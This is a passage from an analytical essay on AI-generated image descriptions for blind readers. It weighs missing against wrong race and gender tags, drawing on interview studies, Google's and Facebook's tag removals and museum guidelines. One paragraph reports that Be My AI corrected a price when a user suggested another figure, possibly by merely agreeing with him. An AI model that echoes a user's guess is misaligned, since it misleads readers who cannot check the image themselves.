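Many of these wishes rest on an argument from equality. A sighted person who looks at a photograph immediately gets some idea of the people in it, so a description meant to give blind people access to the photograph should give them a comparable idea. The eleven participants who often wondered about others' appearance argued along these lines, but added that access does not justify hurtful descriptions. One of them, who has never been able to see, said that leaving out appearance reinforces the belief that blind people neither need this information nor make judgements based on it.

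Leaving out race and gender is also not fully neutral, because readers may make their own assumptions. Six participants gave such details at least occasionally, on social media or when speaking at disability events, partly because they thought people assume everyone is white, cisgender and nondisabled unless they hear otherwise. The Indian participant said other blind people regularly assumed she was white. A blind reader who hears "three people" may therefore think she knows more about them than the system has told her. A missing tag can then leave her with the same false belief as a wrong tag, although she would probably give up her own assumption more easily than a statement from an app.

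The argument doesn't settle what counts as comparable. Sighted people see hair, skin and clothes, and infer a gender or race from them, sometimes wrongly. A reader who hears only "woman" gets the inference without the evidence. On this view, equal access requires a good description of what is visible. Two participants disagreed. They thought that a sighted describer who has made an assumption about someone's identity should pass it on, because otherwise only blind people are left out. They have a point when the reader needs to know how other people see someone. The man who quarrelled with the activist, for example, needed to know that most people would take her for a woman, whether or not her photograph proved she was one.

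Other participants worried about emphasis. A sighted viewer may notice someone's skin colour without dwelling on it, but a person listening to a description hears every word, and a detail repeated for every picture begins to seem like the main point. One participant mentions their light skin and dark curly hair every few photographs so that friends have the information, and otherwise leaves them out because "the point is that I'm wearing this bracelet". A system that describes each image separately cannot do this unless it keeps track of what each listener has already heard about the person pictured.

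Some participants feared that describing race, gender and disability would encourage prejudice among blind people. Blind people can be prejudiced too, and Bennett and colleagues mention a 2020 presentation at which Black blind activists described racist treatment by other blind people. But the participants who raised this fear also said that blind people should not, as a matter of principle, be denied the information. They were right, since sighted people get the same information and can be just as prejudiced. The fear is a better argument against biased descriptions than for leaving these details out. If a system described Black people in less flattering terms than white people, a sighted user could look at the picture and disagree, while a blind reader might have only the description to rely on.

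Descriptions of appearance can also burden the people described. One participant worried that if such descriptions became normal, people from minorities would feel pressed to reveal more about themselves than they wanted to. She thought this unfair, since the information matters in some situations because of racism, transphobia and ableism, which are not their fault.

### What to say when the describer does not know

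The participants almost all agreed on wording. They wanted describers to find out how the person pictured identified, if they could, by asking or looking at a profile, and to use the same words. When the describer could not find out, 24 of the 25 participants thought appearance language more suitable than identity language. This means mentioning skin tone and hairstyle without naming a race, clothes and accessories without naming a gender, and a cane without naming a disability.

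This is the strongest agreement in the study, and it concerns the option that avoids both errors. Under the threshold rule, it suggests that most of these readers would put the harm of appearance language fairly low. But participants also saw problems with it. A few of the transgender and non-binary participants wanted descriptions to affirm their gender by getting it right, which appearance language cannot do. Some people of colour worried that "light" and "dark" feed colourism, which is prejudice based on shades of skin. Another participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. Such a reader is not told the person's identity and cannot use the description to infer it. Fourteen of the 25 participants were totally blind when interviewed, but 17 had visual memories of what people look like, so the group as a whole could use such words better than some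 readers could.

### Whether AI should describe appearance at all

In the final part of each interview, Bennett and colleagues asked participants for good and bad reactions to the idea that AI might describe people in ways that indicate their race, gender or disabilities. Fifteen participants brought up AI bias unprompted. The interviewers raised it with the rest, using examples such as the Gender Shades project, in which commercial systems misclassified darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men. They then asked everyone to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation.

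Most participants were excited about the possibilities at the start. One said, "I favor something rather than nothing", even if the system got some people's identities wrong. After weighing both sides, six participants still wanted companies to release such descriptions and improve them later. Nine were hopeful about the future but thought companies should not release the feature yet. The other ten doubted that the feature was appropriate at all, given how much discrimination there is and how companies have used people's data.

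The nine who wanted to wait were worried about readers as well as the people in the pictures. A blind person whose only source of information about an image is an AI description has no particular reason to check it, so biased descriptions could spread prejudice among blind people. One participant pointed out that the description is the reader's first impression of the photograph. If a sighted person corrects it later, the reader has to unlearn the first version and work out what else it affected. Some thought that releasing a tool known to be biased, on the grounds that it helps disabled people, would show that companies hold products for disabled people to a lower standard. One participant expected that an automatic system would misgender them whenever they uploaded a picture of themselves, and that they would have to correct it each time.

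The participants wanted more information about appearance than they were getting, and they gave good examples of the problems its absence caused. This is evidence that missing tags do harm, but not that they do more harm than wrong ones. It therefore doesn't settle the matter in favor of Katzman and colleagues' second developer, who decides that erasing groups is worse than sometimes applying a wrong tag. When the participants compared the two harms for AI, only six clearly favored release, while the other nineteen preferred to go without, at least for the time being.

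The comparison also has weaknesses. The interviewers made sure bias had come up before they asked for a verdict, which may have made some participants more cautious. The sample left out blind people who are white and cisgender, who are less likely to be harmed by a wrong tag and might have been more willing to accept the risk. Finally, the interviewers asked about releasing the technology in general, a much broader question than whether to show one tag at a given level of confidence. Someone could oppose a general release in 2021 and still want the tag "woman" for a picture where the system was nearly certain and the reader had a reason to ask.

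The nineteen did not want these details left out permanently. Twenty-four of the 25 thought that AI descriptions would be more respectful if they used appearance language, and 24 said that such descriptions are ethical only if people can control how a system describes them and opt out of the analysis. One suggestion was for social media platforms to put the pronouns from a user's profile into descriptions of their pictures, so that readers would learn the person's gender from the person. This would remove the dilemma for everyone who fills in a profile, although participants who were not publicly out wanted to choose who could read which description.

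### What newer tools have changed

The AI that Bennett's participants knew was crude. Seeing AI, a Microsoft app, guessed people's age and gender. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, tried it on pictures of themselves. It sometimes described a happy 35-year-old woman and sometimes a happy 50-year-old man, which the participant found both funny and frustrating. A cisgender woman let her child and friends play with the same app, and the girls were delighted when it overestimated their ages. The harm of a wrong tag evidently depends a good deal on whether the person faces the same mistake elsewhere.

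Be My AI gives much fuller descriptions. Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of its early version, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and collected 50 of its descriptions from participants and social media. Be My AI helped participants in social situations and gave them information about who people were, but it also got people's age or gender wrong, invented details and presented opinions about fashion as description. When participants suspected a mistake, they relied on their memory of a place, on sounds, on their own judgement or on a sighted helper, though memory and sounds are little use for a photograph of a stranger.

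Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so we can learn little from the study about how often today's tools make these mistakes. Greater accuracy would meet some of the nine hopeful participants' conditions, but it would not answer the sceptic who pointed out that two people who look the same can differ in gender, race and disability.

AI descriptions have become part of everyday life. The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 adult AI users in the United States between July and October 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of participants with disabilities used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of participants without disabilities. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a further analysis, examines the 290 blind and low-vision users of these tools. Just over half used them at least once a day, and 78%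 used them to describe photographs.

Of these 290 people, 21% said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, against 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that this may be because blind users cannot check by looking, and because they use the tools for more important things. Another possible reason is that blind and low-vision users had many more chances to run into an error, since only 9% of the sighted users relied on AI descriptions daily. The risk per use may be no higher. The report's examples concern tax forms and medicine. In one, an app gave someone instructions to chew four tablets when the product was a tube of ointment, and the person noticed the mistake because the instruction was absurd. A wrong gender rarely sounds absurd, so the reader may never notice it, and it may hurt someone else, which a survey of readers would almost entirely miss.

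In the survey, 68% of disabled users of visual descriptions rated them mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that blind people are too trusting, because the disabled group included sighted people with other disabilities, and daily users may know the tools better. But Bennett and colleagues noted years earlier that previous research had found screen reader users trusted AI descriptions more than they should, although their own participants said they did not trust them. Hildebrandt (2026) reports in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* that these systems often answer without any sign that they are guessing.

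Even so, disabled people do not put access above everything else. Hanuschock and Silverman asked users whether they would rather have AI or a human read them sensitive information. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% preferred AI. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of other users did. The question was about users' own documents, but the answers contradict the common assumption that disabled people will give up privacy to get information. Developers should be equally wary of assuming that disabled people would accept any amount of harm to the people in their pictures.

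### Asking for the missing detail

A missing tag does a reader less harm when she can ask about the people in a picture, and she doesn't have to hear about their looks if she doesn't want to. Her question also shows that the information matters to her in this picture, which no general rule about uses can show. Asking an app may also be less embarrassing than asking a friend.

*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, first in the laboratory and then in everyday life, where they kept diaries for ten days. It covered 418 interactions in all. This appears to be the University of Maryland study whose finding about lengthy answers Mirchandani reported. In the diaries, participants typically entered about ten words and got back 160. The app always began with a general description, and six of the eleven objected that they could not ask their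 question first. Many wanted a brief overview with the option of hearing more. They also differed over which details they wanted. A man who had lost his sight later in life wanted exact shades of colour, while a woman blind from birth wanted only broad colour descriptions.

Participants asked at least one question in about three-quarters of their diary interactions, so it seems realistic to leave out details until the reader asks for them. But the researchers had encouraged participants to experiment, which probably raised the figure. Most questions were about objects, rooms and printed text, though one woman used the app to examine a photograph of herself. She identified herself by her striped dress and white cane, then checked her earrings and shoes.

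Being able to ask questions is of little use if the system does not answer them. One participant, who wanted a neutral account of everything visible, began asking Be My AI detailed questions after it left out parts of an image as "inappropriate". He objected to a decision made on his behalf that he could discover only by chance.

Asking the app again is also a poor way to check its answer. When the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the label read $69.99, and the app corrected itself. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had examined the image again or merely agreed with him. A reader who doubts the word "woman" and asks whether the person might be a man could get the same ready agreement, whether or not it is correct. Unlike the price, which someone in the shop could check, the person's gender can be confirmed only by that person, whom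 the reader usually has no way to reach.

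## Removing tags on social media platforms and photo services

A developer can prevent doubtful uses of the tag "woman" by stopping the system from ever applying it. Google did this with "gorilla" in its photo app, and with "man" and "woman" in a service it sells to other companies. Facebook did it with gender words in the descriptions it generates for screen reader users. Facebook's case is the hardest for the argument that mitigations should be chosen by use, because one team did both jobs that Katzman and colleagues assign to separate developers.

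### Four ways to remove a tag

A typical tagging model turns a picture into a long series of numbers, called its internal representation, and uses them to calculate a score for each tag in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks the tags to show. A developer can intervene at several points in this process.

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tag from the vocabulary, so that the model never scores it | Any use of the word, even if a filter fails | Related words that do the same harm, and much of what the model has learned about the things the tag named |
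| Block the tag at output, so that the software discards it whatever its score | Any display of the word | The score itself, which other features may still use |
| Raise the tag's confidence threshold | Wrong tags with middling scores | Wrong tags with high scores, and more missing tags than before |
| Replace the tag with a broader word, such as "person" for "woman" | Errors about the detail, while the reader still learns that someone is there | Any harm in the broader word, since "animal" also demeans a Black person |

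Blocking is usually the quickest of these, because the developer doesn't have to change the model. Users can't distinguish blocking from deletion, because a search for the word finds nothing in either case.

A tagging model with no gender tags can still carry information about gender in its internal representation. Researchers can test for this by training a second, simpler model to guess people's gender from that representation. If it does much better than chance, the information is there. Katzman and colleagues take such a result to suggest that the system is using gender where it shouldn't, for instance in choosing between "doctor" and "nurse". The result seems too weak to establish that, because a representation that records long hair and a dress would let the second model guess gender even if the tagger ignored those features when it chose a job. But it does show that the model can still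 have the information it would need to stereotype women after the tag "woman" is deleted.

### Google Photos and "gorilla"

In the summer of 2015, soon after Google launched its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from applying the tag to anything. Two former employees told The New York Times, in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023), that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to test it before release. Blocking the tag fixes neither problem. Some years later, according to a person familiar with the incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing, and Google had to correct it before customers got it.

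Journalists have tested the block at least twice, first in WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (January 2018). Google Photos could find baboons but not gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, so searches were already failing for more than the original word. Some of the missing apes appeared in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". WIRED also uploaded more than 10,000 pictures of people from face-recognition research. A search for "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of women, and "African american" returned only grazing antelope. The app could evidently sort people by gender but, for the most part, not by race. The results don't show whether Google had blocked the race words or never trained the system to apply them.

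The New York Times ran the second test in 2023, using 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. The only primates it found were lemurs, which look much less like people. Google may have widened the block to baboons after 2018, although the two tests used different pictures. Apple's app had the same gap, except that a search for "gorilla" found a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word was printed on it. Amazon's app returned a range of primates for "gorilla", accepting wrong tags to avoid missing ones. Microsoft's app found no animals at all, which looks more like a weak search tool than a decision about gorillas.

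The reporters also tried Google Lens, which searches the web using a photograph. Lens suggested the breed when shown a dog, but when shown a gorilla it brought up photographs of other gorillas without naming the animal. This is good evidence that Google had blocked the word but the model could still recognise gorillas.

A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, had supported removing the tag. She said that people seldom need to label a gorilla, and that in a service with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to somebody. A higher threshold would probably not have been enough. Facebook's users upload about 350 million pictures a day, according to Hanley and colleagues. If a service of that size wrongly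 applied the tag "gorilla" to a Black person in one of every ten million pictures, it would make that error 35 times a day.

The case for the block gets weaker the longer it lasts. Mitchell supported it "at least for a while", and by 2023 it had lasted eight years. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. Outsiders couldn't check, because they couldn't measure the errors of a tag that the apps never applied. The block also affects some users more than others. A sighted person who can't find her gorilla pictures by searching can scroll to the day she went to the zoo. If the same block applied to spoken descriptions, a blind visitor might never learn that the gorilla was in the picture.

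It is unclear whether the block is still in place. The Museum of Failure's undated exhibit text, *Google PHOTOS*, says it remained "nearly a decade later" but reports no test. No newspaper seems to have repeated the experiment since 2023, and Google has changed the search itself. Its newer Ask Photos feature uses Gemini models to search a user's library (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*). Users who don't opt in keep the older search, according to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, and Google has also built the older search into Ask Photos to speed up simple queries such as "dogs". A search for "gorilla" could therefore go through either system or both, and a block in one would not necessarily apply in the other.

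### Gender tags in Google Cloud Vision

On 19 February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision, which Schwemmer and colleagues had tested on portraits of members of Congress, began returning words such as "person" in place of "man" or "woman". Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* give the reason that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and cite the company's principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Because this is an objection to inferring gender from appearance at all, a more accurate model wouldn't resolve it. The notes announce an improved labelling model in August 2024 but don't mention restoring the gendered words.

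Google could also have cited errors as a reason for removing gender tags. VentureBeat, reporting the change, cited a University of Colorado Boulder study of gender recognition by Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others. The systems were right more than 95% of the time for cisgender men and women, but they classified 38% of trans men as women and were wrong about everyone who had no gender identity, because they could only answer male or female. A higher confidence threshold would have withheld some of the false tags, but "person" is correct for everyone. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who led the study, welcomed Google's decision.

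Replacing "woman" with "person" leaves the other tags unchanged. A congresswoman tagged "woman", "hairstyle" and "smile" is no better off if only the first tag changes to "person". Other tags can also indicate gender. VentureBeat noted that systems from companies such as Microsoft could label people as waitresses or as a "military woman". A developer who wants to remove gender has to check the whole tag vocabulary for such words, including "bride" and "businessman".

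The replacement also applies to every customer, whatever they are building. It probably matters little to a company that uses Cloud Vision to index holiday photographs, since most of its users search for beaches and dogs, but a company that uses it to write alt text loses a word that some of its readers want, without having chosen to. That company could switch to another supplier. Hanley and colleagues found that in April 2021 Amazon Rekognition still predicted "male" or "female" from a person's face, and that Microsoft's captioning service seemed to mention gender in some cases and not others.

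### How Facebook arrived at 97 concepts

Hanley and colleagues pieced together how Facebook chose its tags, using the company's papers, posts and press interviews. Thirty people went through 200,000 randomly selected photographs from Facebook's users and named three to ten prominent things, or "concepts", in each. Facebook took the 200 most common concepts as candidates, then removed 103 of them, leaving 97. It rejected concepts to do with personal identity ("woman", "man", "girl", "boy"), adjectives that depend on context ("young", "happy") and concepts that are hard for an algorithm to learn ("landmark").

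The ranking by frequency had already excluded many words before anyone asked whether they were sensitive. A list made this way tends to leave out objects used mainly by small groups, even if nobody intends it. For example, a menorah may be the most important thing in a family's photograph, but it is unlikely to be among the 200 most common things on Facebook.

The remaining concepts also had to meet a standard of accuracy. Hanley and colleagues report confidence levels of about 80% and up to 98%, but Facebook's 2016 engineering post gives a minimum precision of 0.8, with some concepts as high as 0.99. Precision is the share of pictures given a tag for which the tag is correct. Suppose the system applies "beard" to 100 pictures, half with a confidence score of 98% and half with a score of 62%. If those scores are well calibrated, the tag's precision is 80%, even though half of its uses have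 only a 62% chance of being correct. If Facebook set its standard by precision, the weights of 4 and 49 that the threshold rule gave for wrong tags may be too high. In this example, the system shows tags with scores as low as 62%, which implies a weight of only about 1.6.

Facebook treated race differently from gender. A representative told a journalist that the system would need much higher confidence in sensitive cases, including those involving race, whereas Facebook excluded gender words at any level of confidence. The company's research paper doesn't mention race, and none of the example concepts in its engineering post refers to a race, so this rule may never have applied to an actual tag.

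With these standards, Facebook could find at least one concept in just over half of the photographs on the platform. For the rest, screen reader users got no description of the content. Facebook had chosen the concepts from a much wider range that its recognition engine could detect, and the same engine served other features. Leaving a concept out of alt text therefore didn't mean Facebook had stopped detecting it.

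### Why Facebook preferred to leave words out

Facebook's reason on gender resembled Google's, in that it called gender identification "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than what a photograph may show. It also worried about mistakes more generally. The project's leader said that in some cases "no data is better than bad data", and Fortune (2016) reported that the company favoured precision over quantity for fear of misleading visually impaired users.

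Schiller and Farivar (2017), two of the company's researchers, drew a similar conclusion in *Accessibility Research* from interviews with blind users. In their example, a system mistakes a small woman for a child, and a reader who knows that her friend has no children might then post an embarrassing comment. Yet "child" stayed on the list, evidently because Facebook thought that a high standard of accuracy was enough protection against that mistake. Fear of errors alone therefore doesn't explain why it removed "woman". The decision must rest largely on the view that a picture can't show a person's gender.

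Facebook considered ways to keep more tags. It tried reading out the system's confidence in each concept, but users found this "cumbersome and hard to interpret", and Schiller and Farivar's participants thought it made the system sound ominous or robotic. Facebook settled for opening every description with "Image may contain", which expresses the same doubt about a near-certain tag as about an uncertain one. It also considered asking the people who posted pictures to check the descriptions. This would have caught many errors, but Facebook feared that blind users would feel indebted to their friends, and that the friends would do a lot of work on pictures no screen reader user ever opened.

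Facebook tested whether its short descriptions helped. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes a two-week field study in which the company randomly assigned about 9,000 VoiceOver users to get the descriptions or go without them. Schiller and Farivar report that about 550 blind or visually impaired people answered the survey that followed. Among those with the descriptions, 42% said it was extremely hard to tell what recent photographs were about, compared with 73% of those without them. In the first group 23% found it somewhat easy, compared with 2% in the second.

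This is good evidence that a few reliable words are better than none, but not that gender should be left out, because nobody in the study received descriptions that included it. Facebook could have tested the claim about bad data by comparing the 97 concepts with a longer, less reliable list, but it compared them only with no description. When it asked for suggestions, 26% of respondents wanted more detail about the people in the pictures.

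### "Ten people, car"

The best-known criticism of the feature came from the artist Lior Zalmanson, who ran famous photographs through it for a 2017 exhibit called "Image May Contain". Facebook described a photograph of President John F. Kennedy in an open car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car." Chancey Fleet, a blind accessibility advocate, said the exhibit's descriptions were "stripped of valence". She has also called the feature "famously useless in the blind community", in contrast to the glowing reviews from mainstream outlets. On 3 July 2019, a fault stopped Facebook from showing pictures and left sighted users with only the alt text. Many complained on Twitter about how vague it was.

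Removing sensitive words only partly explains why the description was so poor. If Facebook had restored "man" and "woman", the Kennedy description might have become "eight men, two women, car", which is hardly better. "President" and "motorcade" are probably too rare to have reached the top 200, and no list of common things could convey what was about to happen. The most useful addition would have been Kennedy's name. Matt King, a blind accessibility specialist at Facebook, complained that everyone else could see when a picture showed Donald Trump and that he should be able to know it too.

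The earlier example of the suffragists' march is a clearer case of over-removal, because a rule that bars gender words from every picture bars them even when gender is central to the picture.

The list also kept words, including "beard" and "jewelry", that hint at what Facebook had removed. A reader who hears "one person, beard" will probably think of a man, and one who hears "one person, jewelry" may well think of a woman, with less reason. Hanley and colleagues couldn't tell whether Facebook meant to offer such clues or had kept the words because its annotators often mentioned them. Either way, the company no longer states anyone's gender, and the person depicted won't see the reader's guess. But the reader has to guess from whatever the list happens to include, so a man without a beard and a woman without jewelry are both described only as "person".

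Sina Bahram, a blind consultant who has advised museums on describing their pictures, objects to leaving things out because they are difficult. He wouldn't mention a wheelchair in every picture, but he thinks that avoiding the subject leads to "implicit censorship". His objection is a strong reply to a blanket rule like Facebook's, but a weaker case for automatic gender tags, because he was talking about museum staff, who can consider each picture and look up who is in it. Fleet's complaint isn't a request for such tags either, and most of Bennett and colleagues' participants preferred to go without them, at least for now. They did want words for appearance, but Facebook's list had few. For example, Hanley and colleagues found no public statement by the company about describing skin tone.

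### More concepts, but the same caution

Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) reports that the list grew more than tenfold in January 2021, from 100 concepts to over 1,200. (Hanley and colleagues give the starting figure as 200, which was the number of candidate concepts.) The original model had learned from pictures that people labelled by hand, which was too slow for a longer list. The new one learned from billions of public Instagram pictures and their hashtags. Facebook sampled these pictures from around the world, used hashtags in many languages, and checked the concepts across gender, skin tone and age. It reported that the system could now recognise weddings partly by traditional clothing, where an older approach might have recognised only those with white dresses. This reduces erasure by expanding what the system can recognise, and it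 doesn't require the system to tag anyone's ethnicity.

The new descriptions could also mention where people and objects were in a picture and which were most prominent. Screen reader users had asked for more information about pictures from friends and family and less about others, so Facebook kept the default description short and offered a longer one on request. But it still left out concepts it could not identify reliably. Users had told the company that accuracy mattered most, and it promised them as much information as possible, "but only correct information".

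In 2016, Facebook rejected the tag "landmark" as too hard for an algorithm to learn. Five years later, its example of the new system's output was "May be a selfie of 2 people, outdoors, the Leaning Tower of Pisa." Better technology had removed the reason for leaving landmarks out. The description still didn't mention the two people's gender or race, and Hanley and colleagues found no comment from the company on whether its policies on either had changed.

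Facebook has announced one further removal since then. In November 2021 it stopped naming people in the descriptions, as part of a wider cutback in its use of face recognition. It is unclear whether Facebook or Instagram still withholds the tag "woman" in 2026. Their 2021 policies are weak evidence of what they do now, particularly if they have moved to models that write whole sentences, because a list of approved concepts can't control what such a model writes.

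## Choosing the words for a description read by blind and low-vision people

Developers can have a description tell the reader about a person without using a word like "woman". The description can give details of the person's appearance, name them, or repeat what they have written about themselves. It can also call them a "person" and let the reader ask for more.

### One photograph, six descriptions

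Suppose a local newspaper's website has a photograph from a council meeting about step-free access to the railway station. The speaker is a poet called Lata Fernandes, who has brown skin, short grey hair and gold earrings and uses a wheelchair. Fernandes is non-binary, as they explain in the biography on their website, but strangers usually take them for a woman.

| Wording | Example | What the reader learns | Risk for Fernandes |
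|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" alone | "A person speaking at a lectern" | What is happening, but almost nothing about the speaker | Readers may imagine someone quite different |
| Appearance language | "A person with brown skin, short grey hair and gold earrings, in a wheelchair, speaking at a lectern" | Some of what a sighted reader sees | Readers may guess "woman", and the words dwell on looks |
| Identity language | "A disabled Asian woman speaking at a lectern" | A quick impression, with no sign of which parts are guesses | The description misgenders them |
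| Name | "Lata Fernandes speaking at a lectern" | Who it is, if the reader has heard of them or looks them up | Strangers can trace them |
| Own description | "Lata Fernandes, a non-binary British Indian poet, speaking at a lectern" | What Fernandes has chosen to tell people | The words may reach people they did not write them for |
| Detail on request | "A person speaking at a lectern", with more available | As much as the reader asks for | Depends on the answer |

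Only the identity language contains a false statement. But "person" alone may be less safe than it looks, because readers may fill in the missing details themselves. *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text*, University of Colorado Boulder's guide for people who write descriptions by hand, quotes the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson, who thinks that someone who reads "a person" will probably picture somebody like themselves. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) cites social psychology research in which people tend to assume that an unspecified person is male. These predictions differ, and neither comes from a test of alt text. If either is right, many readers of "a person speaking at a lectern" will imagine someone unlike Fernandes.

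### Three doubts about a word

A developer may hesitate to use a word such as "woman" or "wheelchair" for several reasons, which need different remedies. Hanley and colleagues distinguish doubts about accuracy, about the category and about relevance. Better training data or a higher confidence threshold can reduce doubts about accuracy.

Doubt about the category is harder to remove. The meanings of words such as "Asian" and "disabled" vary across times and places. Even if they didn't, a picture might not show whether the word applied, since many disabilities are invisible and race involves much more than looks. Doubt can also be greater at one end of a scale than the other. Facebook rejected "young", which has no clear boundary, but kept "baby", which people rarely argue about.

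The remaining question is whether a word is relevant, since it can accurately describe something visible in the picture and still not be worth mentioning. Relevance depends partly on what the picture means and partly on how the reader, the person who posted it and the person depicted are related. The University of Colorado Boulder's guide gives an example where the picture's meaning determines what is relevant. A course on the civil rights movement uses a photograph of activists, many of them disabled, to show how disability advocates joined forces with other groups. Alt text that mentioned only "people in a crowd" and the words on their sign would omit the reason the course uses the photograph.

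Hanley and colleagues use "wheelchair" as their test case. There is little doubt about the word's accuracy or about the category, but its relevance varies. In a description of the photograph of Fernandes at the council meeting, it suggests that the speaker has first-hand experience of the station's stairs. If the newspaper later runs a portrait of Fernandes with a review of their poems, the same word may draw attention to a disability that is unrelated to the book.

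Irrelevance is a weaker reason for leaving out a word than the other two. A false tag misinforms the reader, while an irrelevant but true one takes her a second to hear and may draw unwanted attention to the person in the image. The remedy can also be milder, such as moving "wheelchair" from the short description to a longer one that the reader hears only if she asks. Putting the word on a blocklist would also remove it from the description of the council meeting.

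Hanley and colleagues warn developers not to assume that resolving one concern resolves them all. For example, the very high confidence threshold that a Facebook representative described for race addresses only accuracy.

Relevance is also the hardest of the three for software to judge. Facebook's list of concepts reflected what usually matters in photographs, not what matters in a particular one. A vision-language model can do better because it accepts text along with the image. The newspaper could supply the headline about step-free access, which could justify mentioning the wheelchair. But the headline contains no information about the reader, who may be a stranger or one of Fernandes's oldest friends.

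### How two museums do it

Museums faced these questions before platforms did. Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's policy with the 2021 guidelines of the Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, and the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago. People write the descriptions at both museums.

| | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Mention it where "clearly performed and/or verifiable"; otherwise "person" and "they" | "Person", unless gender is clearly evident and verifiable |
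| Skin and race | Skin tone in the terms used for emoji; "black" or "white" where obvious; ethnicity where known and verified | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned"; terms such as "Latino" where obvious and known |
| Age | Terms from "baby" to "older person" | Much the same |
| Disability | Describe physical disabilities | No guidance |
| Names | Name recognisable people and describe them as well; possibly not private individuals | Name clearly recognisable figures |

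Cooper Hewitt starts from the principle that describers should share whatever they can see with people who cannot see it. The museum warns that describers who follow an instinct for political correctness tend to leave out information. Its rule on disability is narrower than it looks, since its sample descriptions mention a wheelchair without naming anyone's condition.

The two museums' rules on gender differ by a couple of words. The MCA requires gender to be both evident and verifiable, so a describer who knew nothing about Fernandes would write "person". Cooper Hewitt's "and/or" lets a describer rely on performance alone, so someone who thought that Fernandes's earrings performed femininity could write "woman". Hanley and colleagues note that the museum's sample descriptions use gender throughout. One exception is a photograph of two people whose gender is unknown. Its description mentions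 a halter top, a bare shoulder and long hair, which many readers will take as hints about gender.

A museum can work this way because it has few pictures and plenty of time. The MCA's collection had 2,500 pieces in 2021, and Facebook's users upload that many pictures in less than a second. A museum's describer can look up the sitter, read the curator's notes and think about what matters in the work. Visitors also expect a museum to direct their attention, whereas Hanley and colleagues think Facebook may prefer to look like a neutral channel between its users. Museum visitors seldom appear in the works on show, so a bad description rarely misdescribes the person reading it, though it easily can on Facebook.

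These advantages reduce doubts about accuracy and relevance, but they barely reduce the doubt about the category, because a careful describer who writes "woman" based on someone's clothes is still inferring gender from appearance. Verification is the exception, because a museum that checks how a sitter identifies no longer relies on the picture, and a platform can do the same for anyone who has supplied the information.

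### The case for appearance language

When no one can verify the identity of a stranger in a photograph, the usual recommendation is to use appearance language. Of Bennett and colleagues' 25 participants, 24 preferred it to identity language. Hanley and colleagues explain its appeal as a compromise between two kinds of autonomy: the people depicted can still choose whether to say who they are, and blind readers can draw their own conclusions, or none, as sighted people do. If a platform withheld every detail that might hint at gender, it would be deciding for blind people which inferences they may make. Hanley and colleagues think this could reasonably be called paternalistic.

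They also make an argument from privacy. A reader's conclusion that someone in a picture is a woman stays private, but if a platform attaches the word "woman" to the picture, the person depicted may see it and know that others have read it too.

The same paper also sets out objections. The developer still has to choose which details to include, and the reader's conclusions depend on that choice. Sighted people judge gender from many cues, some too subtle to list, while a system supplies a few obvious ones such as hairstyle and jewellery. The reader is therefore not in the same position as a sighted person. This objection is weaker for a model that writes whole paragraphs than for Facebook's list, but even a paragraph leaves out most of what is visible.

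Each detail matters more in a short description, as the red nail polish did in the earlier example. Details also change each other's meaning. A reader who hears "long hair" may guess differently about the person than one who hears "long hair" and "guitar". A developer who approves words one by one can't foresee these combinations.

A more fundamental objection is that appearance and identity are not fully separate. If everyone in a society had similar skin, people might have no reason to talk about skin tone. We notice and name it because it has become a marker of race, so the phrase "brown skin" already reflects racial categories. This is a good reason not to treat appearance language as pure observation, but describing the speaker as having "brown skin" is still a weaker claim than calling them "Asian". Anyone who can see the picture can check it, and it leaves the speaker's ancestry open.

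### How much gender a physical description carries

Some supporters of appearance language go further and claim that it is gender-neutral. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested this claim in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They collected 316 descriptions of physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline". Of these, 170 came from language models, 96 from six popular novels, and 50 from people who had looked at pictures of faces and listed the features that made them associate each face with a gender.

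They then asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given attribute. Each participant rated an attribute for only one of the three genders, so nobody compared the genders directly. The 14,706 ratings average about 16 for each combination of attribute and gender.

Participants associated 53% of the attributes significantly more with one gender than with the others. The average rating across all attributes was 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people. Non-binary people received the highest rating on the fewest attributes, and few of those differences in rating were statistically significant. Participants also agreed least about non-binary people.

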